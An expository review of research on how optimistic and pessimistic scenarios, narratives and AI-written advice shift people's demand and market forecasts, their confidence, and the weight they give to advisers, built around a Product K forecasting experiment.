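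Some critics of the Linda problem argue that readers make no error because they take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That objection doesn't apply to the Istanbul experiment, where each analyst saw only one version. But this also means that no analyst contradicted themselves. The two averages can't both be right, and the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. The invasion story may have made a remote event seem too likely. Or the first group may not have thought of an invasion, and the story gave the second group a legitimate reminder. In that case, the estimate for a suspension of relations from any cause should rise to at least 0.47%.

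### Describing an outcome in parts

Tversky and Koehler offered a general explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. People attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

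support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B).

Spelling out the parts of a description usually raises its support, because it brings to mind possibilities that the short version left out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "demand falls" has a support of 2 and "demand doesn't fall" has 8, so the manager puts the chance of a fall at 20%. If someone instead asks about a fall "because of the supplier, a rival's price cut, a weak economy or anything else", the event is the same, but its support might rise to 3.5. The manager would then put the chance at about 30%.

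Stories can make every outcome seem more likely in turn. Suppose a fall in demand has a support of 2, steady demand 6 and a rise 2, which gives probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. The manager then reads a story about each outcome and judges how likely that outcome is right after reading. If each story doubles the support for its own outcome and leaves the other two unchanged, the manager will put the fall at 33%, steady demand at 75% and the rise at 33%, which add up to about 142% before rounding.

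Thinking through scenarios can lead experts to assign probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent about two decades scoring political experts' predictions, found this in exercises he described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* (Econlib, 2006). The experts thought through possible futures for Canada, including ways it might break up, and for the Japanese economy. Their probabilities added up to about 100% beforehand, but after the Canadian exercise the average expert's total was 158%. Tetlock's explanation was that "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible", and that experts found it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind.

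Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but in this exercise foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected. Hedgehogs dismissed the strange hypotheticals. LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was larger for scenarios that described change than for those in which things stayed the same, and larger again for more detailed scenarios. Experts who imagined alternative histories also gave probabilities that added up to well over 100%. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) likewise found that experts strongly committed to a theory were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way.

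When Tetlock pointed out the contradiction, hedgehogs tended to go back to the probabilities they had given before the exercise. Foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had reached during it, which keeps part of the error. If the manager above scales the total of 142% back to 100%, the chances become about 23.5% for a fall, 53% for steady demand and 23.5% for a rise. The manager started from 20%, 60% and 20%, so the two dramatic outcomes still seem more likely than they did at the start.

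The evidence that scenario exercises make forecasts less accurate is weaker. Econlib reports that experts raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen, but most unlikely events don't happen, even when 10% was the correct probability. There were also only two exercises, so LeCompte is right to call this part of the evidence limited. The total of 158% is an error regardless of what happened to Canada.

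### Whether the story form itself persuades

Researchers on narrative persuasion study whether a message, such as a warning, is more persuasive as a story than in another form, such as a list of risks. The leading theory is that stories persuade through transportation, an absorption so deep that readers pay more attention to the story than to their surroundings. Absorbed readers are less likely to notice that someone is trying to persuade them, and so less likely to think of counterarguments.

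Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 experiments that compared a single story with a message giving reasons and evidence. The experiments measured people's responses immediately and again 1 to 180 days later, about two months on average. The differences below are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive figure means the story was more persuasive.

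| Outcome | At once | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Attitudes | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.30) | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Intentions | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.23) |
| Behaviour | not measured | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.28) |
| Beliefs | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17) | 0.11 (−0.11 to 0.34) |

These effects are small. A difference of 0.14 means that the average reader of the story was more persuaded than about 56% of those who got the plain message, where 50% would mean no difference. An earlier meta-analysis of health messages found almost the same figure, 0.13. The advantage also lasted, which is a little surprising for a single exposure.

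Beliefs are the outcome closest to a judged probability, and they showed no reliable difference at either time. Only five or six of the 14 experiments measured beliefs, so the intervals are wide enough to allow an effect as large as the one on attitudes. Twelve of the experiments dealt with health topics such as cancer screening, not with how a market might develop.

Transportation, or absorption in a story, explained little of the effect. People who got stories reported more absorption, but this accounted for only about 0.01 of the immediate difference of 0.14, and after a delay its contribution was no longer reliable. Oschatz and Marker warn that their data had limited power to test this. Even so, a manager who reads a scenario without becoming absorbed in it may still be affected by it.

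Effects this small are hard to detect. An experiment with two equal groups needs about 800 people in each to have an 80% chance of finding a difference of 0.14. The 14 experiments averaged about 200 people per experiment, both groups combined, which gives roughly a one-in-six chance of finding it. A single study that reports a strong effect of storytelling, or none, is therefore weak evidence. In *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion*, Sun, Li and Wang (2025) reviewed 17 meta-analyses published between 1997 and 2023 and examined, among other things, the statistical power of the original studies.

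Oschatz and Marker compared stories with other messages, so their results don't show how much either kind of text changes readers' views. Banerjee and Momsen (2025), in *(Un-)scientifically Spun*, measured this directly with 2,346 US adults. Participants rated how harmful current CO2 levels are for the environment, from 0 to 100, before and after reading one short text. An early version of ChatGPT wrote the texts, which the researchers call narratives because they tie facts into a story with a conclusion. Some texts stressed the harm CO2 does, some its benefits, and some reached no conclusion. Each came in a scientific and an unscientific style, with the same facts in the same order, and nobody told the participants where the texts came from.

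The alarming texts raised the average rating from 63.6 to 69.6, while the reassuring texts lowered it from 64.7 to 46.1, about three times as far. The inconclusive texts left it almost unchanged, so answering the question twice doesn't explain the shifts. The researchers could not say why reassurance had the larger effect. Part of the reason may be that ratings had less room to rise. Participants who began above 70 averaged about 86, and the alarming texts hardly changed their ratings, while the reassuring texts lowered the ratings of people who began equally high to about 63.

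These shifts are large for a few paragraphs from an unknown source. A drop of 18.5 points is about two-thirds of the standard deviation of the first ratings. The style of the text mattered much less. The unscientific version of the reassuring text lowered ratings by 20.5 points and the scientific version by 16.5. This 4-point gap was only marginally significant. It equals about 0.13 standard deviations of the changes, which is about the same as the advantage of stories over plain messages in Oschatz and Marker's analysis.

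The two studies suggest that a text's claims matter much more than whether it is a story, but they don't settle the matter for scenarios. Banerjee and Momsen had no group that read the same facts as a list, their texts described the present rather than a possible future, and they asked how harmful CO2 is, not how likely anything is to happen. The participants' willingness to do a tedious task that raised money for carbon offsets didn't change.

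## How readers weigh an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario beside data

A gloomy story can make a fall in demand seem more likely. In the experiment behind Product K, adding a hopeful story neither cancelled this effect nor reminded students that demand could go either way. Goodwin and colleagues compared students who had only charts with students who also had both stories. The researchers wrote the stories themselves, as in almost every other experiment on paired scenarios.

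### What the students forecast and ordered

The participants were 68 business students taking a forecasting course at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each received charts of the past 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets and forecast demand for week 21. Demand in all six series varied randomly around 125 units, with a standard deviation of 12.5 in three series and 25 in the other three. Twenty-three students saw only the charts. Another 23 also saw one optimistic and one pessimistic scenario for each product, both mildly worded, and the remaining 22 saw strongly worded versions. The scenarios carried the neutral labels "Scenario A" and "Scenario B".

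The best forecast for every product was 125. Students who saw only charts missed it by 16.88 units on average. Those who also read a mild pair of scenarios missed by 24.27, and those who read a strong pair by 23.37. If the scenarios had no effect, chance would produce differences this large about 4 times in 1,000. The gap of about seven units is roughly the typical difference between two students in the same group, which is a large effect for a few paragraphs of text. The difference between the mild and strong groups was small enough to be due to chance.

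Forecast Pro, a commercial forecasting program using only the numbers, missed by 10.67 units. Even that was far from the best possible result. Averaging the 20 weeks for Product K would have given a forecast of 121.6, which missed by 3.4, and this method should miss by three or four units on average across similar series. The program probably gave recent weeks extra weight too.

The stories made students' errors larger in both directions, whether they forecast too high or too low. They didn't raise or lower forecasts overall. When the researchers let errors above and below 125 cancel out, the three groups had similar average errors.

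The stories did not make the students more cautious either. The researchers calculated the standard deviation implied by each statement of confidence. For the calmer demand series, where the true figure was 12.5 units, the implied figure averaged 4.8 for students with charts alone, 5.5 with the mild pair and 5.4 with the strong pair. The averages for the noisier series were similar, at 5.4, 6.3 and 5.3, although the true figure was 25. The differences between groups could easily be due to chance, and only 6 of the 408 implied figures were too high.

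Lawrence and Makridakis (1989) had already found this insensitivity to noise in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*. They gave 18 series to 350 MBA students, whose intervals responded strongly to a series' trend but too little to its randomness. Goodwin and colleagues explain that people seem to picture the steepest lines that the chart might follow next and use those as the limits. On a flat series those lines are nearly flat, so the interval is far too narrow. The students' confidence gives no sign that a story about a supplier stoppage added a steeper line, as might have been expected.

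The students then had to turn their forecasts into production plans. The company could make 750 units in total, or 125 of each of the six products. The researchers scored each plan on the chance that stock would cover demand, averaged over the products, and on expected unit sales. These two goals conflict. Making 125 of each product gives the highest expected sales, about 705 units, but only an average 50% chance of covering demand. (The paper prints 695.8, but the normal distribution it assumes gives 705.) Making 150 of five products and none of a noisy sixth raises that average chance to 76.9% but cuts expected sales to 620.5.

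| Group | Average miss | Chance of covering demand | Expected sales | Expected sales after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts only | 16.88 | 44.9% | 665.2 | 694.1 |
| Charts and mild pair | 24.27 | 42.2% | 628.4 | 680.8 |
| Charts and strong pair | 23.37 | 42.6% | 642.9 | 698.5 |

The students who read stories made worse plans on both measures, and the reason seems to be that the stories made their forecasts worse. For the last column, the researchers replaced each student's point forecast with the program's, kept whatever margin the student had added or taken off, and shared out any unused or excess capacity equally. After this correction, the groups performed about equally well. Most students in every group had left capacity unused, 65% of those with charts alone and 73% or 74% of the others, but that difference could have been due to chance.

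The students didn't notice this. On a scale from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree), the two groups that had read stories gave average ratings of 4.38 and 4.25 to the statement that the stories were useful for constructing forecasts, and 4.09 and 4.10 to the statement that they gave important additional information. The students never learned how accurate they had been, so they could only judge by how the task felt. A manager who finds a pair of stories helpful therefore has little reason to conclude that they improved the forecast.

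### The pull of the latest week

To find out where the extra error came from, Goodwin and colleagues fitted an equation to all the forecasts, using a method that allows for each student having made six of them. With the small terms included, it is

forecast − 125 = −2.28 + 1.06d + 3.27S + 2.00H + 0.46dS + 0.18dH − 0.52SH

where d is the latest week's demand minus the average of the series, S is 1 if the student read stories and 0 if not, and H is 1 for a noisy series and 0 for a calm one. Only the three terms 1.06d, 0.46dS and 0.18dH differ reliably from zero.

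Suppose a calm series ends with a week 10 units above its average. The right adjustment is zero. According to the equation, students with charts alone would forecast 1.06 × 10 = 10.6 units too high. For students with stories, the slope is 1.06 + 0.46 = 1.52, so their forecasts would be 15.2 units too high. On a noisy series, the errors would be 12.4 units with charts alone and 17.0 with stories. If the last week were 10 units below average, the forecasts would be too low by the same amounts.

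A slope above 1 is surprising because earlier researchers had found that people forecasting a flat series choose a value between its average and its latest value, which would give a slope between 0 and 1. Where the slope was 1.06, the students ignored the average and forecast roughly a repeat of the latest week. Where it was 1.52, their forecasts were about one and a half times as far from the average as the latest week was, as if the last movement were the start of a trend.

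For Product K, demand was 99 units in the latest week and averaged 121.6, so d is −22.6. The full equation then gives a forecast of about 99 from students who saw only the charts and about 92 from students who also read the stories. Demand had never been as low as 92 in the 20 weeks on the chart, and 92 is close to the 90 units that the manager earlier assigned to a week in which the supplier crisis had actually happened.

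The stories led the students to give more weight to the latest week, which accounts for nearly all of the lost accuracy. The slope was 43% steeper with stories than without, and the average miss was 44% larger with the mild pair of stories and 38% larger with the strong pair.

### Whether readers dropped one of the stories

Goodwin and colleagues infer that students used the scenario that matched the recent change in demand and discounted the other. After a fall, for example, the optimistic scenario would have seemed irrelevant. They base this on earlier research in which people given several clues ignored the one that disagreed with the rest, to keep their picture consistent. In *Why/when can scenarios be harmful for judgmental demand forecasts*, a set of conference slides on the same experiment, Gönül, Goodwin and Önkal (2020) describe the scenarios as justifications. An optimistic scenario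 gave people a reason to read a rise as the start of better times, and a pessimistic one gave them an explanation for a fall.

This fits what happens when people take a story's outcome as given and look for evidence that matches it, but it is still an inference. The researchers recorded students' forecasts, confidence and orders, but not which story they paid attention to or how likely they thought each one was. No group read only one story, so the experiment can't show that students disregarded the second one.

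At least two other explanations would produce the same slope. Both stories describe a change, so reading them may have persuaded students that demand was about to move, and students may then have used the latest week to judge the direction. In that case, they believed both stories a little and discounted neither. Or the stories may have taken up time and attention that students would otherwise have spent on the whole chart, so they relied on the last point instead of all 20. The design also doesn't separate responses to the last value from responses to the last change, because in every series a final week above the average was also a rise, and one below it was also a fall.

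An experiment that shows some students only one story could distinguish between these explanations. If readers ignore the opposing story, a student who sees only the gloomy story after a bad week should forecast about the same as one who sees both. If both stories merely suggest change, the hopeful story should worsen forecasts even on its own, by leading students to treat a fall as lasting.

Both stories about Product K also contained the right answer, in their dullest sentences. The hopeful one begins by calling demand stable, and the gloomy one describes sales as stable within a reasonable band. A student who relied on either sentence would have forecast sales near the chart's average.

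The students' response could be reasonable. The gloomy story reports the supplier dispute as a present fact, and students could not have known that the researchers generated demand independently of the stories. To them, a bad week might have been the first sign that the dispute was hurting sales. Suppose a student assigns a 10% chance that the dispute has already cut demand to 90, a 10% chance that the hopeful events have already raised it to 150, and an 80% chance that it is still at 125. With the noise in a calm series, a week of 99 is nearly seven times as likely at a level of 90 as at a level of 125. Bayes' rule then raises the gloomy story's chance from 10% to about 46%, makes the hopeful one very unlikely, and gives a forecast of 109.

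This is the best case for cutting the forecast by that much, and it is generous, because the dispute could hardly have caused last week's dip. In the story, demand falls only if customers learn of the problem, and then only in the next period. Even so, the student in this defence ends up at 109, well above the latest week, while the equation puts students who read the stories at 92, well below it. Students who read no stories were already forecasting about 99. Some discounting of the opposing story can be reasonable when the data bear on which story is coming true, but it is harder to defend a forecast that goes past the data in the direction of the congruent story.

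An AI assistant may make this worse. Several models extend the latest trend themselves, so a manager who asks for a baseline and two scenarios could get a forecast that already leans toward the scenario the manager is inclined to believe.

### Forecasting each story separately

In the production experiment, students had to say what would happen. In two further experiments, also published in 2019, Goodwin and colleagues asked people what product demand or the level of a stock market index would be if a particular story came true. Some people saw one story, and others also saw a second with the opposite outlook. The second story should have made no difference to the forecast for the first, but it produced a contrast effect. People judging a best case gave higher forecasts if they had also seen a worst case, and people judging a worst case gave lower forecasts if they had also seen a best case.

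Suppose the manager would forecast 90 units from the gloomy story alone and 150 from the hopeful one alone, and that seeing both shifts these figures to 85 and 155. (The size of the shift is invented.) If the manager still gives each story a 10% chance, the average forecast stays at 124 because the two exaggerations cancel. If the manager has dropped the hopeful story and given the gloomy one a 43% chance, the forecast falls from 110 to about 108, so the hopeful story has made the forecast worse even though the manager gave it no weight.

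Contrast might help managers who use the two forecasts as the ends of a range. They would get 85 to 155 instead of 90 to 150, and people's ranges are usually too narrow. But in these experiments, seeing both stories moved the two forecasts further apart and also made people more confident in each, although neither story contained information about the other's world.

### What pairs do to confidence

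Experiments have mostly failed to find that giving people several scenarios makes them less sure of themselves, which is the usual argument for doing it. Goodwin and colleagues describe an experiment by Schnaars and Topol (1987) in which people forecast sales from past figures, and some also read an optimistic, a pessimistic and a "middle ground" story. The stories made forecasters more confident but no more accurate. The middle story matters here because AI assistants often add a base case unasked. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that readers may fix on a middle story and stop thinking about the extremes, so they left it out of their own experiment.

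*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) compares two earlier experiments that reached opposite conclusions. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had psychology undergraduates forecast matters such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who read none. Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students choose their own strategic issues and forecast quantities such as profit margin or market share. After using scenarios, the students widened the ranges around their forecasts.

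Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting than Kuhn and Sniezek's participants did, which may have helped them turn a story into a number. But Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment is the stronger test because it included a group that went without scenarios. Schoemaker had no such group, so the wider ranges may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

Phadnis and colleagues also ran their own studies, with experienced people making real decisions. Transport planners in the United States invited carriers, shippers, officials and academics to judge investments such as highways, rail lines and ports over a 30-year horizon. The exercise was far more thorough than reading two paragraphs about a phone. Each expert received a detailed narrative with charts and spent the morning working through that one scenario in a group. In the afternoon, they watched videos of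 all the scenarios and heard the other groups' judgments.

The experts' average confidence barely changed in either study. At a state transport department, the experts gave a yes or no both before and after the workshop in 343 cases, and they were "highly certain" in 158 of these before and 157 after. At an ocean port, where the researchers used a finer scale, average confidence was 0.811 before and 0.814 after. Individual judgments changed more, 55% of them in the first study and about 70% in the second. The studies had no comparison group, because the planners needed everyone's views, so some of those changes may only reflect people answering the same question differently the second time. After the morning session, experts became keener on investments that looked useful in their assigned scenario and less keen on those that didn't, as if that single scenario were a forecast.

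Two accounts of the production experiment disagree about whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use*, a set of conference slides by Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2020), summarises the experiment with the line "Scenarios reduce overconfidence". The published paper by the same three researchers reports that scenarios did not reduce it, and is the better source because it gives the tests. The same slide also reports that optimistic and pessimistic scenarios did not differ in their influence on orders, although the experiment never showed one without the other.

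Across these experiments, stories sometimes raised confidence and sometimes did not change it. The only experiment that found lower confidence had no comparison group. A manager who asks for a best and a worst case in order to feel less certain may end up just as confident, or more so.

### When a statistical forecast is also on the page

Many managers start from a forecast that their company's software produces, which the students in the production experiment did not have. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013) gave people past demand and a statistical model's forecast, and then a best-case story, a worst-case story, both or neither. People who got stories made smaller changes to the model's forecast, according to the 2020 slides, and were more confident in their intervals, according to the review in the production paper.

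This looks like the reverse of the Product K result, where stories drove forecasts further from the best answer, but both results can hold. A model's forecast gives readers a starting point, and a story that makes the number seem sensible may be a reason to leave it alone. Without a model's forecast, the most obvious starting point is the latest week on the chart, and the stories lead readers to rely on it more. If this explanation is right, a manager who sees the software's 122 beside the two stories should drift less than one who sees the stories with only the chart. Stories would also help people accept a bad model forecast as readily as a good one. No experiment has compared the two arrangements directly.

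The 2020 slides also describe a newer experiment in which people could see a model's forecast. In its first phase, 118 people forecast demand for 18 phones. Each person read only optimistic or only pessimistic stories, in mild or strong language. For example, demand for Product D had levelled off at a little over 210 units. The model forecast 222, and one story warned of a severe downturn that might start very soon. Both the outlook of the story and the strength of its wording affected people's forecasts.

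Strength had made no difference in the production experiment. Readers may notice strong language in a single story but discount it when an equally strong story argues the other way. Alternatively, the 45 students who read pairs may have been too few to reveal an effect of wording. Goodwin and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that people have trouble turning the strength of a verbal argument into a number.

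In the second phase, the researchers formed 59 two-person teams. One member had read the optimistic stories and the other the pessimistic ones, and the two had to agree on a forecast. The effect of the optimistic story's wording on the agreed forecast depended on how strongly the pessimistic story was worded. This suggests that teams took both stories into account, which single readers in the production experiment may not have done. But the slides show how far forecasts moved from the model's number, not how close they came to the truth, so they give no reason to think that the teams were more accurate.

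### The objection that the stories were too short

Paul Goodwin, who led both 2019 papers, has since argued that such experiments may be a poor test of scenarios. In *Can Narrative-Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, Goodwin and Wright (2025) accept that there is little evidence that scenarios reduce biases in people's forecasts. They suggest that this may be because the stories were abbreviated and the forecasters had no part in writing them. They think scenarios can still supply a rationale that makes a forecast easier to accept, and that combining them with a quantitative model can expose inconsistencies and hidden assumptions.

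The objection is fair for scenario planning as Shell practised it, with long research behind each story, because a student who reads a paragraph about a phone hasn't worked out any of the causes. But the studies of longer exercises leave the question open. The transport experts had detailed narratives and a whole day, and their average confidence did not change, though they hadn't written the scenarios either. Tetlock's experts worked through possible futures themselves, and their probabilities added up to more than 100%. Working through scenarios may help people understand causes better while also making each outcome they consider seem more likely.

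When an assistant writes a pair of stories on request, they are short, and the forecaster reads them without helping to write them. The stories in these experiments had the same features, so the experiments are a good test of assistant-written scenarios even though they are a poor test of Shell's method. Goodwin and Wright's argument is a reason for a manager to spend a week building scenarios with colleagues, but not to expect more from two requested paragraphs than the Bilkent students got from theirs.

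### Pairs written by AI

No published experiment appears to have measured the forecasts of readers shown an optimistic and a pessimistic AI-written scenario beside a data series. The nearest experiment tested everyday judgments. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 multiple-choice questions that test common sense, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, with the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. For each answer, GPT-4o wrote one argument that it was plausible and another that it was implausible. People rated the answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both.

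One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o's argument for this answer mentions quiet and comfort, and its argument against mentions that people often share bedrooms. Like a requested scenario, each argument describes circumstances that would matter if true, but neither adds any information about the person in the question, so an ideal reader would not change their rating. The figures below are changes in the average rating, compared with ratings that other people gave without seeing any argument.

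| Answer | For only | Against only | Midpoint of the two | Both shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, correct | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.83 | −0.75 |
| Social, wrong | +0.47 | −0.49 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| General, correct | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.76 | −0.65 |
| General, wrong | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0.00 | −0.17 |

People who saw both arguments ended up close to the midpoint between the effects of each argument alone. They seem to have blended the arguments, while the Bilkent students seem to have picked one. The setting may explain the difference. Raters of the bedroom answer had only a general sense of what is plausible, while students forecasting Product K had a chart whose last point favored one scenario.

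Even with blending, the pair of arguments made correct answers harder to tell from wrong ones. Wrong answers kept roughly their original ratings, but correct ones lost about 0.7 of a point. For the social questions, the gap between the average ratings of correct and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 to 0.97. Part of that drop may reflect a difference between the people who rated with arguments and the earlier group who rated without them. Palta and colleagues also found that a supporting argument on its own lowered the ratings of correct answers. They suggest that readers take an argument that something obvious is plausible as a hint that it is only plausible. An optimistic story might backfire in the same way if it made a manager who was already sure of steady sales wonder why they needed defending.

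A more realistic forecasting study used AI but did not show participants a pair of scenarios. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), writing in *Harvard Business Review*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, and others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and their forecasts improved. Because everyone forecast the same share, which group did better depended partly on which way its price happened to move.

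An assistant's story could connect a scenario to the latest data for the reader, which none of these studies has tested. The researchers' Product K stories never mention the last week on the chart, and both call demand stable, so the students had to connect the gloomy story to that week themselves. If a manager pastes 20 weeks of figures into a chat and asks for a worst case, the assistant's story may begin by pointing out that demand has already slipped to 99.

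## How much weight readers give to advice from an AI

People who receive someone else's estimate usually move their own part of the way towards it. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that people covered. It averaged 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Age, gender and national culture made no difference.

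A manager who forecasts 122 units for Product K and hears 142 from an ordinary colleague would therefore settle near 129. If the colleague is equally accurate and independent, the best answer is the average, 132, so the manager would move too little. With a scenario, the same habit would move the manager too far. If the gloomy story has a 10% chance of coming true, it justifies lowering a forecast of 125 only to 121.5. A weight of 0.37 on the story would lower the forecast to 112, and even the weight that people give to a poor adviser would lower it to about 114. These experiments used numbers offered as best estimates, so they don't prove that readers treat stories this way, but they suggest that people find it hard to give an adviser's figure as little weight as an unlikely story deserves.

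An average can also hide what individuals do. If 37 of 100 managers adopted the gloomy story's 90 units and the other 63 ignored it, the average weight would be 0.37, although nobody had moved 37% of the way. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a newer meta-analysis of 49 studies and over 100,000 observations, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues separately counted the people who ignored advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. In some studies, though, people ignored the advice more often than they compromised.

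### When the adviser is an AI

Bailey and colleagues finished collecting studies in early 2021, before chatbots were in common use. More recent experiments suggest that an AI's figure gets about as much weight as a person's. In Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people on a university course played a game in which they ran a city and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. After making a first forecast, they saw advice presented as coming from a company AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had written all of it beforehand.

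| Adviser | Fitted weight (95% interval) | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The two columns summarise the same forecasts but rank the advisers in opposite orders. The fitted weight is the single number that best reproduces everyone's final forecasts, and it depends mostly on people whose first forecast was far from the advice. Suppose one person starts 10 units from the advice and moves 2, while another starts 100 units away and moves 70. Their average weight is 0.45, but the fitted weight is 0.70. The gap between the columns suggests that people moved by a larger share when they started further away. Forecasts in this game could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000, so someone who started far from the advice may have been guessing. A manager with 20 weeks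 of demand figures is unlikely to start that far off, so the averages of about 0.4 are probably the better guide.

The differences between the advisers were all small enough to be due to chance. Each adviser also came with its own tasks, in the same order for everyone, so the game can't isolate the effect of the label.

When participants saw forecasts from both AIs, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the company AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the participant's own first forecast. If the manager starts at 122, the company AI forecasts 125 and the personal AI forecasts 105, these weights give a final forecast of about 118.

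Some rounds of the game resembled a pair of scenarios. In these, the company AI's figure was exactly as far from the true outcome as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side, so averaging the two would have given the exact answer. Participants still missed by 24.9 units on average, compared with 30.3 when the company AI's advice was not adjusted in this way, and that difference could be due to chance. Most of the remaining error seems to have come from participants holding on to their first forecasts. The manager's problem is harder, because nobody places an optimistic and a pessimistic story at equal distances from next week's demand.

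In spring 2024, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Do People Follow AI Advice?*) had 400 South Korean employees divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each employee then saw one of two AI recommendations, a riskier portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a more cautious one from GPT-4o, and could revise their choice. Both models had used the same product information. The employees' final portfolios reflected about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. Eighty-one percent changed their portfolios, and on average they moved about half of the way from their first choice to the recommendation. A short written rationale made no detectable difference.

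Because the employees were randomly assigned one of the two recommendations, the experiment is good evidence that an AI's slant influences its users. If two assistants forecast demand of 125 and 105 units for Product K and the same share of that gap carried over, their users' final forecasts would differ by about 7 units. The employees who saw the riskier recommendation took more risk, but neither recommendation led to a detectably better balance of risk and return. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison.

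### A good assistant, an overconfident one and ChatGPT

The weight people give to advice measures how far they move toward it, not whether their forecasts become more accurate. In *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult an AI assistant throughout. One group's assistant was designed to give advice in the style of a superforecaster. Another group's was designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often such events usually happen). A control group had a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions.

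Both stronger assistants improved accuracy, by between 24% and 28% compared with the control group. One question had an outsized effect on the results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and removing a question after seeing the results can make a difference look more reliable than it is. The control group's assistant also gave different advice and used a weaker model, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed to the gain.

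The overconfident assistant made the same kind of mistake as a gloomy story that doesn't account for 20 weeks of steady demand, yet people still did better with it than with the weaker model. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a slanted story would help a manager who already has a good forecast. The article came out in early 2025, so the models are at least about two years old. Newer models forecast much better, which should make good advice more useful but might also make an overconfident assistant more convincing.

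The executives who forecast Nvidia's share price with ChatGPT, by contrast, did worse than those who talked with colleagues. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that each executive had first seen a chart of recent prices and made a private forecast for one month ahead. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT relied on past trends, that executives deferred to it as an authority, and that it lacked the caution people feel when a price has risen a long way. They also point to the social dynamics of the peer groups, and recommend combining AI with discussion among colleagues.

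These explanations are plausible, and the trend-following matches what researchers have measured in several models. But the experiment covered one share over one month, so the finding that ChatGPT's users forecast worse depends partly on what the price did next, while their shift towards optimism doesn't. Each executive also had a different conversation, so there was no common figure from which to calculate how much weight they gave the advice, and nobody asked ChatGPT for a fixed pair of scenarios. The result is a reason to be wary of an AI's view of a rising share, but it is much weaker evidence about a flat series like Product K's.

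Schoenegger and colleagues compared a strong assistant with a weak one, while Parra-Moyano and colleagues compared ChatGPT with other executives. Averaging several peers' separate opinions usually improves a forecast, so an assistant could be better than a weaker assistant and still worse than a group of colleagues.

### What an AI label changes

Researchers can test whether people respond to advice or to its source by changing only the name on the same text. In August 2024, finance researchers did this with 1,800 US investors, who all read a forecast that the S&P 500 would return 5% over the next 12 months. The forecast was attributed to Goldman Sachs analysts, to Goldman Sachs analysts using AI, or to an AI model alone. Before reading it, the investors expected a return of 8.29% on average. They moved less towards the forecast, and found it less credible, when it was attributed partly or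 wholly to AI.

In a second experiment with 600 people, naming ChatGPT didn't help. In a third, also with 600, investors first saw the forecast without a source and found it less credible once they learned that an AI had produced it. Investors who knew more about AI responded more to the joint forecast from analysts and AI.

Darrah, Cheung and colleagues found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*. They too gave people identical advice under different labels, and people discounted it less when they believed an algorithm had produced at least part of it. The researchers had expected people to turn against an algorithm after seeing that it was good but not perfect, but two studies designed to detect this effect did not find it. The investors' human adviser was Goldman Sachs, which may explain some of the disagreement, since an unnamed AI could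 easily look weaker than a famous bank but stronger than an unnamed person.

In *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) ran three experiments with stories written by GPT-4 and by people. GPT-4's stories often absorbed and persuaded readers as much as the human ones did, and readers generally argued less against GPT-4's stories. Telling readers that an AI had written a story made them less absorbed and more inclined to argue against it.

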